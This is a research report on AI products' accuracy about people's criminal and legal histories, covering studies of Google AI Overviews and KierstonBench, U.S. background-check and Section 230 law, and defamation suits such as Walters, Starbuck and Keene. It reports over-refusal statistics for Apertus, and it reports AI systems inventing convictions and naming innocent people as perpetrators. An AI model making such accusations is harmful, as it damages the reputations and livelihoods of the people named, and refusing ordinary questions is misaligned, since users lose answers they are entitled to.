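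The cited pages failed to support 11 percent of the claims. Most of these, 7 percent of all claims, appeared on none of the cited pages, and the researchers label them "omitted". Cited pages contradicted another 2.7 percent, and the sources conflicted on the rest. About 58 percent of the Overviews the researchers could check contained at least one unsupported claim.

The 11 percent rate may be too high. The researchers did not read cited social media and video pages, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. Some figures, such as those in a weather forecast, had also changed on the cited page before the researchers captured it. Court dockets change too, so a test on legal histories would have to save the record when the question is asked.

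Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery also found that the credibility of the cited sites had little to do with whether the claims matched their content. An AI product restricted to reputable newspapers could therefore still turn "charged" into "convicted".

Oumi, which sells tools for building this kind of checker, got a much worse result when it tested the Overviews for the New York Times on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. With Google's Gemini 3 model, the Overviews answered about 91 percent of the questions correctly, but the cited sources supported only 67 percent of the claims. Only 39 percent of the Overviews were both correct and fully supported.

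The two tests differ partly in what they count as support. Oumi compared each claim with the passages that Google's links highlighted, whereas Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery used the whole page. A claim supported only elsewhere on the page would therefore fail Oumi's test but pass theirs. Oumi's questions were also chosen to be hard, and its software may be too strict. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of medical Overviews, compared an earlier public version of Oumi's checker with human judgments on 100 statements. The checker and the humans disagreed on 19, and in 16 of those the humans found support that the checker had missed.

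Google said that Oumi's study had "serious holes", according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. A Google spokesperson argued that the SimpleQA benchmark contains wrong answers and does not resemble real searches. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on Google's corrected version of SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on the original. This reply addresses the complaint about wrong answers better than the one about real searches.

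These objections apply less to one of Oumi's comparisons because it used the same method twice. Accuracy rose from 85 percent with Google's Gemini 2 to 91 percent with Gemini 3, according to The Decoder. The share of correct answers that readers could not verify from the links also rose, from 37 to 56 percent. An AI product can evidently become more accurate and harder to check at the same time. For a question about someone's conviction, the gain in accuracy doesn't make up for the answers being harder to check, because the reader usually has no other way to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

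Neither test shows how Overviews handle private people. Half of the trending searches were about sports. Google also withholds Overviews on some sensitive topics without publishing its criteria. Phrasing may affect whether an Overview appears, since 65 percent of the trending searches phrased as questions produced one, compared with 10 percent of the others. If the same pattern holds for private people's names, "Has Jane Doe been convicted?" is more likely to produce a summary than "Jane Doe".

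### Guessing and abstaining

When a model without a search tool is asked about a private person, the right answer is usually that it has no information. Leading models differ greatly in how readily they give that kind of answer. In autumn 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how often each model guessed instead of abstaining on questions it had failed to answer correctly. The rates ranged from 4 to 59 percent. The questions covered general facts, not people.

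A model with a high rate of guessing when it doesn't know the answer can still get few questions wrong overall. If it answers 80 percent of questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59 percent of the rest, it gets about 12 percent of all questions wrong. But a model can correctly answer very few questions about a private person's court cases from memory. If it guessed just as readily there, it would get more than half of those questions wrong. Whether models guess as readily about people as about trivia is untested, and developers may well train them to be more careful about people.

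Before releasing version 1.5 of Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss universities, its makers tested it with questions about private people. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these checks. In one, the testers used a two-stage prompt to try to get the model to describe a lawsuit that did not exist. In the other, they looked for biographies with enough correct detail to identify a real person but with false information about that person's life. They tested in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian.

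The models refused to describe the person in the vast majority of cases. When they did describe the person, they usually added a disclaimer or wrote something a reader could not reasonably connect to a real individual. They almost always rejected the nonexistent lawsuit, except in Serbian. Results varied considerably by name. The team judged these results better than those of other commonly used open models and did not delay the release.

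These results are encouraging but hard to use, because the report gives no counts. The refusals may reflect a general reluctance to answer. On a set of difficult prompts designed to reveal excessive caution, the smaller Apertus model's refusal rate rose from 3.6 to 81.5 percent over the later stages of training, and the larger model's rose from 2.9 to 67.6 percent. Some of those prompts deserved a refusal, so only the increase is informative. But a model that refuses this often may avoid defaming private people without being better at recognizing what it doesn't know. The Serbian result shows that testing only in English can miss problems.

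### Models with records in front of them

A licensed database or a set of court files gives a model much better evidence than its memory. In *Kierston & KierstonBench*, Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) tested what models do with detailed records about people. They simulated about 125,000 residents of Allentown, Pennsylvania, along with their phone, bank, license-plate and government records, including criminal and civil court files. Because they had generated every event, they knew the right answers. Sixteen models each tried 32 tasks once, with up to 20 minutes to search the records and write programs to analyze them.

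Scores ran from −1 to 1. An abstention scored zero, and a wrong identification lost points. A correct full name earned 0.3 because several residents could share it. A correct name and birth date usually earned 0.6, and a correct Social Security number earned 1. The instructions encouraged models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient.

| Model | Abstentions out of 32 | Average score, all tasks | Average score, answered tasks |
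|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 13 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The models linked records easily when the records shared a reliable identifier. All sixteen got full marks on tasks that involved resolving an account and reconciling license plates. But when they had to work out who had left a trail of map coordinates, only five identified the right person, while ten named someone else and one abstained.

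The most worrying results came from five staged crimes, in which the models had to identify a shooter, bomber or kidnapper from records available within minutes. No model identified a perpetrator. In 53 of the 80 attempts, the model accused only innocent people. It abstained in 26 and gave no answer in one. Most of the abstentions came from four OpenAI models, which abstained on all five crimes.

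Some of the false accusations came from models misusing people's legal histories. In the shooting cases, Semenov and Dorofeev found that Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 ranked suspects partly by whether they owned guns or had criminal records, without connecting these facts to the shooting. In the simulated school shooting, this raised the ranking of armed adults who had left the area, but the shooter was a student who had died at the scene. So an accurate record can lead a model to make a new false accusation, and a test that only checks whether models copy records correctly would miss this risk.

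Abstention is useful only if a model abstains on the right questions. GPT-6 Sol abstained on the crimes that nobody solved and was nearly always right when it answered. GPT-6 Luna abstained far more often and was still less accurate on the questions it answered. But even GPT-6 Sol declined to identify someone's home from the records, a task that most models solved.

Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences between models mean little. The benchmark measures detective work, which is harder than reading a docket, so its error rates don't apply to chatbot answers about convictions. It does show that detailed records and encouragement to abstain don't reliably stop a model from naming the wrong person.

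### The missing study

No published test seems to compare AI answers about real people with their certified court records. Lageson and Stewart's comparison of commercial reports with official rap sheets offers a model for such a test, but a study of AI products would need a larger and more varied sample.

Researchers would recruit people who agree to have AI products answer questions about them. Some should have convictions, some only dismissed charges or civil suits, and many no record at all. People with no record matter most for studying false accusations, and Lageson and Stewart's sample could provide little evidence about them. The researchers should also include people with common and rare names, and some people who appear in crime stories as witnesses, victims or reporters.

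Researchers should compare models' answers with certified court records, because state repositories lack outcomes for about a quarter of arrests. Fingerprint-based checks could help find cases that participants forgot or did not mention. Even together, these sources would not prove that someone has no record anywhere, but they would come much closer than a name search.

A single accuracy score would hide the differences that matter, so the study should report at least five.

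| Measure | What to count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | People to whom the answer attributes a charge or conviction they do not have | All participants, with separate rates for those with and without records |
| False negatives | Real charges or convictions that the answer leaves out | All charges and convictions in the certified records that are open to the public |
| Missing dispositions | Cases described without an outcome that the court has on file | All real cases that the answers mention |
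| Namesake errors | People who receive another real person's record | All participants, with separate rates for common and rare names |
| Abstentions | Answers that decline or leave the matter unsettled | All questions, divided by whether the available sources could have settled them |

A product that always refuses to answer would have a false positive rate of zero and an abstention rate of 100%. Whether that is good depends on who is asking and about whom, so the study should report the two rates separately and let others weigh them. It should also count disclosures of sealed records separately, because omitting a sealed conviction is not an error in the same sense as omitting an open one.

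Researchers should ask the same product each question several times, since its answers can vary. They should compare questions that give only a name with questions that add a town and birth year, to see whether the extra details prevent it from confusing people who share a name. They should also compare a neutral question, "Does this person have any convictions?", with one that assumes guilt. Testing the same model with and without search would show which errors search prevents and which it introduces. For answers with links, researchers would need to save the cited pages and check them separately from the court records.

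Measuring rare errors requires large samples. If a product made no false accusations against 100 people without records, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With 300 people, the upper limit falls to about 1 percent. A product with hundreds of millions of users could still make many false accusations at a rate below that limit, but this estimate would be far better than none.

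Participants can consent only for themselves, but when a chatbot confuses one of them with a namesake, its answer may reveal a stranger's record. Researchers could publish the error rates and keep the answers private. Semenov and Dorofeev similarly withheld even their generated records of simulated people, because the invented names and addresses might match real ones.

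## Do background-check laws apply to chatbots, AI search and screening tools?

A company that reports an invented or outdated conviction has duties under the FCRA only if it is a consumer reporting agency. The Act probably doesn't cover a general chatbot or an AI search summary, as long as its maker doesn't market it for screening people. It may well cover a hiring tool, and that question is now before a federal court in a lawsuit over Eightfold AI's hiring tool.

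### The definitions, element by element

Under section 1681a of the U.S. Code, a consumer reporting agency is anyone who regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers to provide consumer reports to third parties, whether for fees, for dues or on a cooperative nonprofit basis. A consumer report is any communication by such an agency that bears on a person's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living. The information must also be used, expected to be used or collected as a factor in deciding whether the person qualifies for credit, insurance, a job or another listed purpose. In practice, the listed purposes include renting a home.

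The two definitions depend on each other. An arrest or conviction plainly bears on someone's character or reputation, so the disputes are about the remaining elements.

| Element | General chatbot | AI summary above search results | Hiring tool built on a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Met for subscribers, doubtful for free users | Doubtful, because advertisers pay and readers don't | Met, because employers pay |
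| Assembling or evaluating information on people | Probably met when it searches for a person, doubtful from model memory | Probably met | Met if it adds outside data, disputed if it scores only what the applicant and employer supply |
| Purpose of furnishing consumer reports to others | Probably not met | Probably not met | Disputed |
| Use or expected use for jobs, credit, housing or insurance | Some users do this, but that may not be enough | Same as for a chatbot | Met |

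Offering answers for free is a weak basis for an exemption. Congress did not say that the reader must be the one who pays, so a company that earns money from advertising beside those answers could still lose on this point.

A product that searches for a person's name, selects several pages and combines them is "assembling" information in the ordinary sense of the word. An answer drawn only from a model's training is a harder case, because the developer collected the training text to teach the model language, not to build files on people.

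The Act's focus on purpose is the main obstacle to applying it to general chatbots, and it can mean that the Act covers a company that deploys a model but not the model's developer. Suppose a startup charges landlords for tenant checks, gathers court records and has another company's model summarize them. The startup is almost certainly a consumer reporting agency, whatever software it uses. The model's developer has a good defense in the Ninth Circuit's *Zabriskie v. Fed. Nat'l Mortgage Ass'n* (2019). The mortgage company Fannie Mae licensed software to lenders, who could enter a borrower's details, import a credit report and learn whether the loan met Fannie Mae's requirements. The court held that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency because the user of a tool, not its maker, performs the action. The panel was divided, as Allen Matkins' *Ninth Circuit's Definition Of "Consumer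 Reporting Agency" Will Help Lenders Stay Compliant* notes, so another appeals court might disagree.

### Is a disclaimer enough?

AI companies can cite their terms of use in their defense. OpenAI's 2024 terms, for example, barred customers from using output about a person to make employment, housing or credit decisions about them. People-search sites have long published similar warnings, but the FTC has taken several of those sites to court.

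Spokeo settled the FTC's case against it for $800,000 in 2012. The company compiled profiles of people from online and offline sources. According to the FTC, it marketed the profiles to recruiters and urged them to look "beyond the resume". In 2010 it changed its terms to say that it was not a consumer reporting agency and that customers could not use the site for purposes covered by the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The FTC alleged that Spokeo did not cut off existing customers who had signed up for those purposes, or otherwise make sure they stopped using the site for them.

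In 2013 the FTC settled with Filiquarian, which sold phone apps for searching criminal records. The company stated in a disclaimer that its products did not comply with the Act, but suggested in its advertising that customers use them to check people before hiring them. The FTC titled its advice to other companies "Just saying you're not a consumer reporting agency isn't enough".

In 2023, TruthFinder and Instant Checkmate, two related people-search sites, agreed to pay $5.8 million to settle FTC allegations. The FTC alleged that they sold reports for decisions about jobs and housing, which made them consumer reporting agencies, but didn't follow the Fair Credit Reporting Act. It also accused them of telling customers that people might have criminal records when they had only traffic tickets. The sites' "Remove" and "Flag as Inaccurate" buttons changed only what the person who clicked them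 saw, and other customers still got the original report. The settlement required the companies to monitor whether their business made them consumer reporting agencies, which a disclaimer alone can't determine.

All three cases ended in settlements, so no court ruled on the FTC's view of disclaimers. The best precedent for companies is *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters* (2019). A Georgia state agency had turned down a job applicant after a search on CLEAR, Thomson Reuters's records platform, wrongly showed a theft conviction. The Second Circuit held that a company is a consumer reporting agency only if it specifically intends to furnish consumer reports. Thomson Reuters had made customers promise not to use CLEAR for such decisions and had taken steps to enforce that promise.

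These outcomes are consistent because a disclaimer is useful evidence of what a company intends, but loses most of its value if the company's advertising or treatment of customers contradicts it. A chatbot company that forbids tenant screening and never promotes it is closer to Thomson Reuters than to Spokeo. Its position would be weaker if it ran advertisements next to searches for "tenant background check", or if it knew that a business customer was sending it thousands of applicants' names and did nothing.

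In December 2024, the CFPB proposed a rule for data brokers that would have made the seller's intent matter less. Information could have counted as a consumer report if the recipient actually used it for a covered decision, even if the seller had not intended that use. Brokers that sold certain financial information, such as credit scores or income, would generally have become consumer reporting agencies regardless of how buyers used it. The CFPB withdrew the proposal in May 2025. If the rule had taken effect, one landlord's use of a chatbot might have been enough to raise the question of whether the law applied to the chatbot. That would have protected tenants but would have been hard for a company with a billion users to manage.

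### Why Section 230 did not protect Public Data

Internet companies may also have a defense under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. In *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data, L.P.* (2022), the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect a site that sold criminal records. Morrison Foerster's *Fourth Circuit Addresses Whether the CDA Bars Fair Credit Reporting Act Claims* describes the decision as the first federal appeals ruling on whether Section 230 blocks FCRA claims against background-report sites.

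The plaintiffs alleged that PublicData.com bought or collected government records, put them into its own format and sold 50 million searches and reports a year. It allegedly removed the dispositions and identifying details from criminal cases and substituted its own short summaries of the charges. When one plaintiff, Robert McBride, applied for a job, the employer bought a report on him. The report suggested that he had been convicted of every offense listed, although prosecutors had dropped several of the charges. He did not get the job, and he learned what the report contained only after suing the employer.

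McBride and two others sued Public Data over its accuracy procedures. They also alleged that it failed to give people their own files and to obtain the promises that the Act requires from employers. The trial judge dismissed all their claims under Section 230, but the Fourth Circuit reversed.

The claims about files and employers' promises were the easier ones. In defamation law, publishing means telling someone other than the person concerned, so a company that refuses to show people their own files is not being sued as a publisher. The claim about employers' promises did not depend on anything false or otherwise improper in what Public Data published. Richardson rejected the argument that Section 230 applies whenever publishing was a necessary step toward the harm. He cited an earlier case in which a product sold on Amazon's website set a buyer's house on fire. Amazon could not escape the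 suit merely because its website had advertised the product.

The accuracy claims were closer to defamation, because a plaintiff has to show that the report was inaccurate and, in federal court, that someone else received it. Richardson left open whether those claims treated Public Data as a publisher. Section 230 did not protect the company from them anyway, because it covers only information from "another" provider. The courts had supplied accurate records, and Public Data had allegedly made them misleading. A website can edit other people's material and remain protected, but not if it contributes materially to what makes the material unlawful. Richardson compared such a contribution to cutting letters out of a magazine to make a ransom note, which goes beyond editing the magazine.

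Goldman (2022), in *Fourth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Zeran and Section 230*, called the opinion "terrible" and argued that it rewrote core parts of *Zeran v. AOL*, the court's leading precedent. In *Zeran*, the Fourth Circuit had listed decisions to "alter content" among the editorial functions that Section 230 protects. Richardson read this to cover formatting and similar changes, but not changes of substance. Goldman has a point that the boundary is unclear, since every summary leaves something out, but it isn't hard to apply when a summary implies that a dismissed charge ended in a conviction.

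### How far the reasoning reaches AI summaries

The Fourth Circuit decided *Henderson* four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Richardson did not discuss AI. His test still fits AI summaries fairly well because it depends on where the error came from. The Virginia woman's case shows how the test might apply.

| What the source contains | What the AI product tells the user | Would Section 230 probably apply? |
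|---|---|---|
| A news story about her burglary arrest | Police arrested her for burglary | Yes, because the product added nothing improper |
| A news story that wrongly reports a burglary conviction | She was convicted of burglary, according to the newspaper | Yes, because the mistake was the newspaper's |
| A court file showing that prosecutors dropped the burglary charge | She was charged with burglary, with no outcome | No, because the product removed the outcome, as Public Data allegedly did |
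| Accurate pages about two women with her name | She has the other woman's robbery conviction | No, because no source connected the two |
| Nothing | She was convicted of fraud | No, because nobody else provided the claim |

The first row is uncomfortable because a faithful summary of an old arrest story can lose someone an apartment just as easily as a summary that drops the outcome of the case. With the faithful summary, though, the omission began with the newspaper. A plaintiff could argue that the company created a new implication by choosing to present the story as an answer to "Has she been convicted?" Courts might accept that argument, but it goes beyond what *Henderson* decided.

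The decision binds federal courts in only five states: Maryland, North Carolina, South Carolina, Virginia and West Virginia. The court assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and Richardson took no position on whether Public Data was a consumer reporting agency. Even if a chatbot company couldn't use Section 230 as a defense, someone suing it under the FCRA would still have to satisfy the statute's definitions, including the one about purpose. *Henderson* may therefore matter more for defamation suits, which have no such requirement.

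### The case against Eightfold

Erin Kistler has about 19 years of experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two product manager jobs at PayPal through web pages with "eightfold.ai/careers" in the address, and got no interview. The next month she and another applicant, Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold in a California state court.

*Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (Sagafi, Aaronson, McNerney and colleagues, 2026) alleges that Eightfold scores applicants from 0 to 5 on how likely they are to succeed in a job, and that employers typically look only at those who rank high. The court may have to decide whether an assessment that an AI system produces for an employer can be a consumer report. The answer would also affect tools that summarize legal histories, although this dispute isn't about criminal records.

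The complaint relies heavily on Eightfold's own documents. According to Sagafi and colleagues, the company advertises that its platform learns from more than 1.5 billion data points. Its privacy policy describes collecting professional information from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, and mentions inferences about an applicant's attitudes, intelligence and abilities. The lawyers say Kistler received no separate notice that anyone would prepare a report on her, no copy of it and no chance to dispute it.

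The plaintiffs need to show that Eightfold prepared consumer reports without following the required procedures, but they don't have to prove that the scores were biased, as the National Law Review points out. California's similar statute sets a minimum award of $10,000, compared with $100 for willful violations under the FCRA, but its minimum doesn't apply to class actions.

Eightfold says its platform uses data "intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers", the National Law Review reports. A spokesman denied that it scrapes social media to build "secret dossiers", according to HR Brew's *AI-powered hiring platform Eightfold AI faces lawsuit over hiring data* (2026). In April the company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it makes software for employers' internal use and that the Act does not cover software that analyzes what applicants themselves provide,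 according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026).

Much depends on whether Eightfold adds outside information about the particular applicant. Its privacy policy suggests that it can. The lawyers allege that it gathered Kistler's social media and location data, but only "upon information and belief", which means they don't yet have proof. If they are right, Eightfold looks like a company that assembles files, but if it only compares Kistler's résumé with PayPal's job description, it looks more like Fannie Mae.

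A middle possibility is that the facts about Kistler all came from her and PayPal, but Eightfold trained its model on other people's careers. Sagafi and colleagues quote a 2024 CFPB circular on background dossiers and algorithmic scores. In it, the CFPB said a company could be assembling or evaluating information if it collects consumer data to train an algorithm that scores workers for employers, or if it generates scores with data from public sources or other employers. The CFPB rescinded the circular in May 2025, according to FindLaw, so the plaintiffs can borrow its reasoning but can't present it as the agency's current view.

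*Zabriskie* is probably Eightfold's best precedent, since it comes from the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the judge. But the court also relied on Fannie Mae's purpose, which was to help lenders determine whether it would buy their loans. Eightfold isn't hiring anyone itself. Employers pay it to help judge applicants, which is much closer to what a background-check company sells.

Eightfold could also cite a case about a LinkedIn feature that helped employers find people who had worked with an applicant. The United States District Court's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2015) dismissed that case, partly because LinkedIn had gathered the information to help its members share it, not to prepare consumer reports. *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* raises another possible defense, the Act's exemption for information "solely" about transactions or experiences between the person and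 whoever makes the report. The word "solely" makes the exemption a poor fit if Eightfold uses data from other websites.

*The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), a lawyer's opinion article in TechTarget, argues that the question belongs to legislators because the plaintiffs are stretching a decades-old law. The law's age alone is a weak objection. During the 1970 debate, a member of Congress warned about people's lives becoming "impersonal 'blips'" in an unthinking machine, so computerized judgments were part of what Congress had in mind. A better objection, which Eightfold also makes, is that Congress regulated a particular kind of business. Eightfold wrote in its final brief that "FCRA regulates consumer reporting agencies regardless of the technology they use", but that it does not regulate every company whose software handles consumer information.

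Eightfold filed that brief in July 2026 (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). By then the case had moved to the federal court for the Northern District of California (Akin, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026). Around September, Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) still described the case as an open test of the law. No ruling on the motion had surfaced by early December.

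The case for applying background-check laws would be easier to make for a tool that searched court records for each applicant and sold employers a summary than it is for Eightfold's. Background-check companies already do this, and using a language model to write the summary would not take a company outside the laws' definitions.

### What an employer owes when it simply asks a chatbot

Suppose the warehouse manager considering the Virginia woman skips the background report and types her name into a general chatbot. If the chatbot company isn't a consumer reporting agency, the chatbot's answer isn't a consumer report, so the FCRA doesn't require the manager to get her written permission or send her any notices. She loses the chance to dispute the answer, although it is probably less reliable than the report would have been.

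Lenders who deny someone credit because of information from a source that isn't a consumer reporting agency must also disclose the nature of that information if the person asks in writing. The Act has no equivalent requirement for denials of jobs or apartments.

The manager's position changes if the company buys a background report and pastes it into the chatbot for a summary, because the report is still a consumer report and all the notice rules still apply. Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law* makes the general point that it doesn't matter whether a recruiter or a model makes the decision. An employer that buys scores from a company like Eightfold takes a related risk. Seyfarth's *Fair Hiring in Focus* (2026) warns that if a court finds that the scores are consumer reports, the employer will have had the duties of a consumer report user all along.

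Other laws apply regardless of where the information came from. Federal law against employment discrimination limits blanket exclusions of people with criminal records, and the agency that enforces it told employers in 2012 that an arrest doesn't prove a crime took place. California's rules on automated hiring decisions also fall under the state's anti-discrimination law, according to Holland & Hart's *California's AI Hiring Rules Are Now in Effect* (2026). Many cities and states restrict when an employer may ask about criminal history. One local ordinance that Seyfarth describes allows the question only after a conditional job offer, generally limits it to convictions from the past seven years, and gives the applicant ten days to respond to a rejection. A manager who asks a chatbot about an applicant's criminal history before making an offer could break a rule like that even if the answer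 is correct.

In California, an employer that collects public records of an applicant's arrests, convictions or lawsuits without using an agency must generally give the applicant a copy within seven days. Applicants can waive this right, but they still get a copy if the employer rejects them because of the records. The rule presumably covers a chatbot's accurate account of a court file. An applicant would need the copy most if the chatbot invented a conviction, but it is less clear that the rule covers this case, because no public record of the conviction would exist.

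## What have courts decided about false accusations made by AI systems?

A person can sue for defamation if a chatbot falsely calls them a convict, even when the chatbot's maker isn't a consumer reporting agency. Few such suits have progressed far. By early December 2026, a Georgia judge had ruled for OpenAI after reviewing the evidence, judges in Delaware and Illinois had let suits against Google continue, and two German courts had ordered Google to stop repeating particular statements. None of these decisions awarded damages.

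### What a plaintiff must prove

Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation, though the details vary by state. In Delaware, as Judge Adams (2026) explains in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the statement must be defamatory, refer to the plaintiff, reach a third party, be understood by that party as defamatory, and cause injury.

Suppose a landlord reads a chatbot's answer that falsely lists a burglary conviction for a Virginia woman. The answer names her and attributes a felony to her. Because the landlord read it, the chatbot's maker has published it in the legal sense. She would have no defamation claim if she were the only person who saw it.

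A plaintiff must also show fault. A private person generally has to prove at least negligence, meaning the company was careless about the truth. A public figure has to prove actual malice, meaning the company knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court set that rule in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), and a plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence to meet it. When the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind. This is harder to show for an AI company than for a newspaper, because an editor reads a newspaper story before it runs, while nobody at an AI company reads an answer before the user does.

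States also differ on whether a plaintiff must prove harm. Many presume harm when someone falsely accuses a person of a serious crime, a doctrine called defamation per se. Tennessee requires proof of harm, although emotional distress can be enough.

### Walters v. OpenAI

The journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun rights group. ChatGPT's summary described the suit as accusing Mark Walters, a radio host who had no part in it, of embezzling the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI. Judge Tracie Cason at first refused to dismiss the case and gave no detailed explanation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*. In May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, she ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

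Her first reason was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes a later judge's summary of what Riehl knew. ChatGPT had given him "flat-out fictional responses" before, he had accepted terms that mentioned incorrect output, and he had seen several warnings. During the same exchange, ChatGPT had also told him it could not provide what he wanted. Riehl did not believe the accusation, and he checked it and published nothing.

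Walters also failed to prove fault. He argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could invent facts. Cason required evidence about this particular answer and found none that anyone at OpenAI could have known it would probably be false. Walters didn't show negligence either, because he offered no evidence of what a more careful company would have done and did not rebut OpenAI's expert. He also conceded that he had lost nothing, and he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a plaintiff can seek punitive damages.

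The decision comes from one state trial court and does not bind other courts. Its facts were also about as favorable to an AI company as possible, since the only known reader was an experienced user who had the real lawsuit at hand. A landlord who asks about a tenant has no court file to check the answer against. But the ruling on negligence could hurt ordinary plaintiffs, because even a private person with real losses would need an expert who can say what OpenAI should have done differently.

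### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, sued Google over 22 statements that he says its AI products made about him between August 14 and October 17, 2025. Several described an invented legal history, including a conviction for violating a restraining order, a 2001 assault conviction, and a guilty plea to reckless endangerment after shooting a man in the leg. One referred to his "confirmed criminal record", and others to abuse of an ex-wife who does not exist. Google did not argue that any of this was true.

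In December 2023, Starbuck posted on X about false statements from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and tagged the company and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him that day, but wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. He posted again that month. On July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements, he sent letters that reached Google's legal department.

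Google asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damages. On July 24, 2026, Adams rejected all three arguments.

To show publication, Starbuck described two strangers who had asked him about accusations they had seen in Google's AI products. He also alleged that output from Google's AI stated that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system he accused of routinely producing false statements. Adams replied that the figure might still be true, and that a judge must draw inferences in the plaintiff's favor at this stage.

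Adams treated actual malice similarly. He had not seen the two letters, but they may have identified the same false statements and reached the people responsible, who then did nothing. Starbuck also relied on another supposed admission by the AI, that Google had deliberately designed it to damage political opponents. Adams let him use this too, while noting that he could be wrong about it. Both admissions are poor evidence, because a model that can produce a false story about a shooting can also produce a false user count or motive. The letters are much stronger evidence if they describe the accusations specifically.

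The ruling decides little about AI. On a motion to dismiss, Delaware courts ask only whether the plaintiff could possibly win, and Adams said that this motion did not require a close look at the novel questions. Google had assumed, for the purposes of its motion, that an AI answer can be defamatory. Starbuck now has to find proof. His own lawyer acknowledged that the two strangers would have to be named and questioned, and that this would probably be a problem. Walters also survived a motion to dismiss but later lost his case.

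### Keene v. Google, and a suit in Minnesota

James Keene pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiring to distribute drugs and received a ten-year sentence. He earned a pardon by going undercover in prison to gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, and his conviction was later expunged. Apple TV turned his memoir into the series *Black Bird*.

Keene alleges that in May and June 2025, Google searches about his net worth and whether he was still alive produced AI Overviews stating that he was serving life without parole. One also stated that he had murdered three women, and another that he was in a prison in Butner, North Carolina. Each Overview cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statement. The life sentence was presumably Hall's, which would make this the same kind of mistake that led to the court reporter Martin Bernklau being falsely described as a child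 abuser.

On September 14, 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin let Keene sue over the three life-sentence statements but not over a fourth, that he "was convicted of drug trafficking", probably because the fourth was close enough to his real guilty plea. If so, the result fits *G.D.*, the New Jersey case in which expungement did not make a true statement false. Federal courts require a claim to be plausible, a somewhat stricter standard than Delaware's, so Keene's success at this stage means slightly more than Starbuck's.

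Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). He says he complained to Google three times in 2025, and that it apologized and blamed an unknown error by its AI. On June 15, 2026, he alleges, an Overview again reported that he was serving life without parole in Butner. If he can prove this, Google's product repeated a false conviction nearly a year after the company acknowledged the mistake. The later statements he lists are weaker support for his case. An Overview in September 2026 called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin", which exaggerates a real offense, and another added weapons to its account of his drug conspiracy. Keene seeks at least $2.5 million on the first page of the amended complaint and apparently $250 million further on, without explaining the difference.

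Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google, alleging that an AI Overview falsely named the company as a defendant in a lawsuit by the state's attorney general. Google moved the case from state to federal court, as Mealey's reported in *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview*. As of early December 2026, there was no known ruling on whether the Overview was defamatory.

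### The German injunctions

German law lets people ask a court to order someone to stop violating their rights, without having to prove that the violator was at fault. Courts can issue preliminary orders within weeks. These orders don't award damages, but they address the harm while it is still happening.

On May 28, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, granted such an order to a publishing house and its subsidiary. When someone searched for the company's name with the German word for "scam", an AI Overview accused it of luring customers into unwanted subscriptions and billing them after phone calls that never took place. Google's autocomplete suggested such searches. The Overview cited a law firm's warning that was about other businesses. Google now faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats one of the prohibited claims. The court rejected a few of the publishers' requests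 and made them pay a fifth of the court costs.

The ruling matters mainly because the Munich judges classified the Overview as Google's own content and held Google directly responsible for it. German courts had treated search engines as indirect infringers, which are generally liable only if they fail to act after someone reports a clear violation. According to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026), the judges reasoned that the system had combined material from several sites into "independent, new, and substantive statements", which Google could have checked against those sites. They also worried that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue, because none of the underlying websites had made the accusations.

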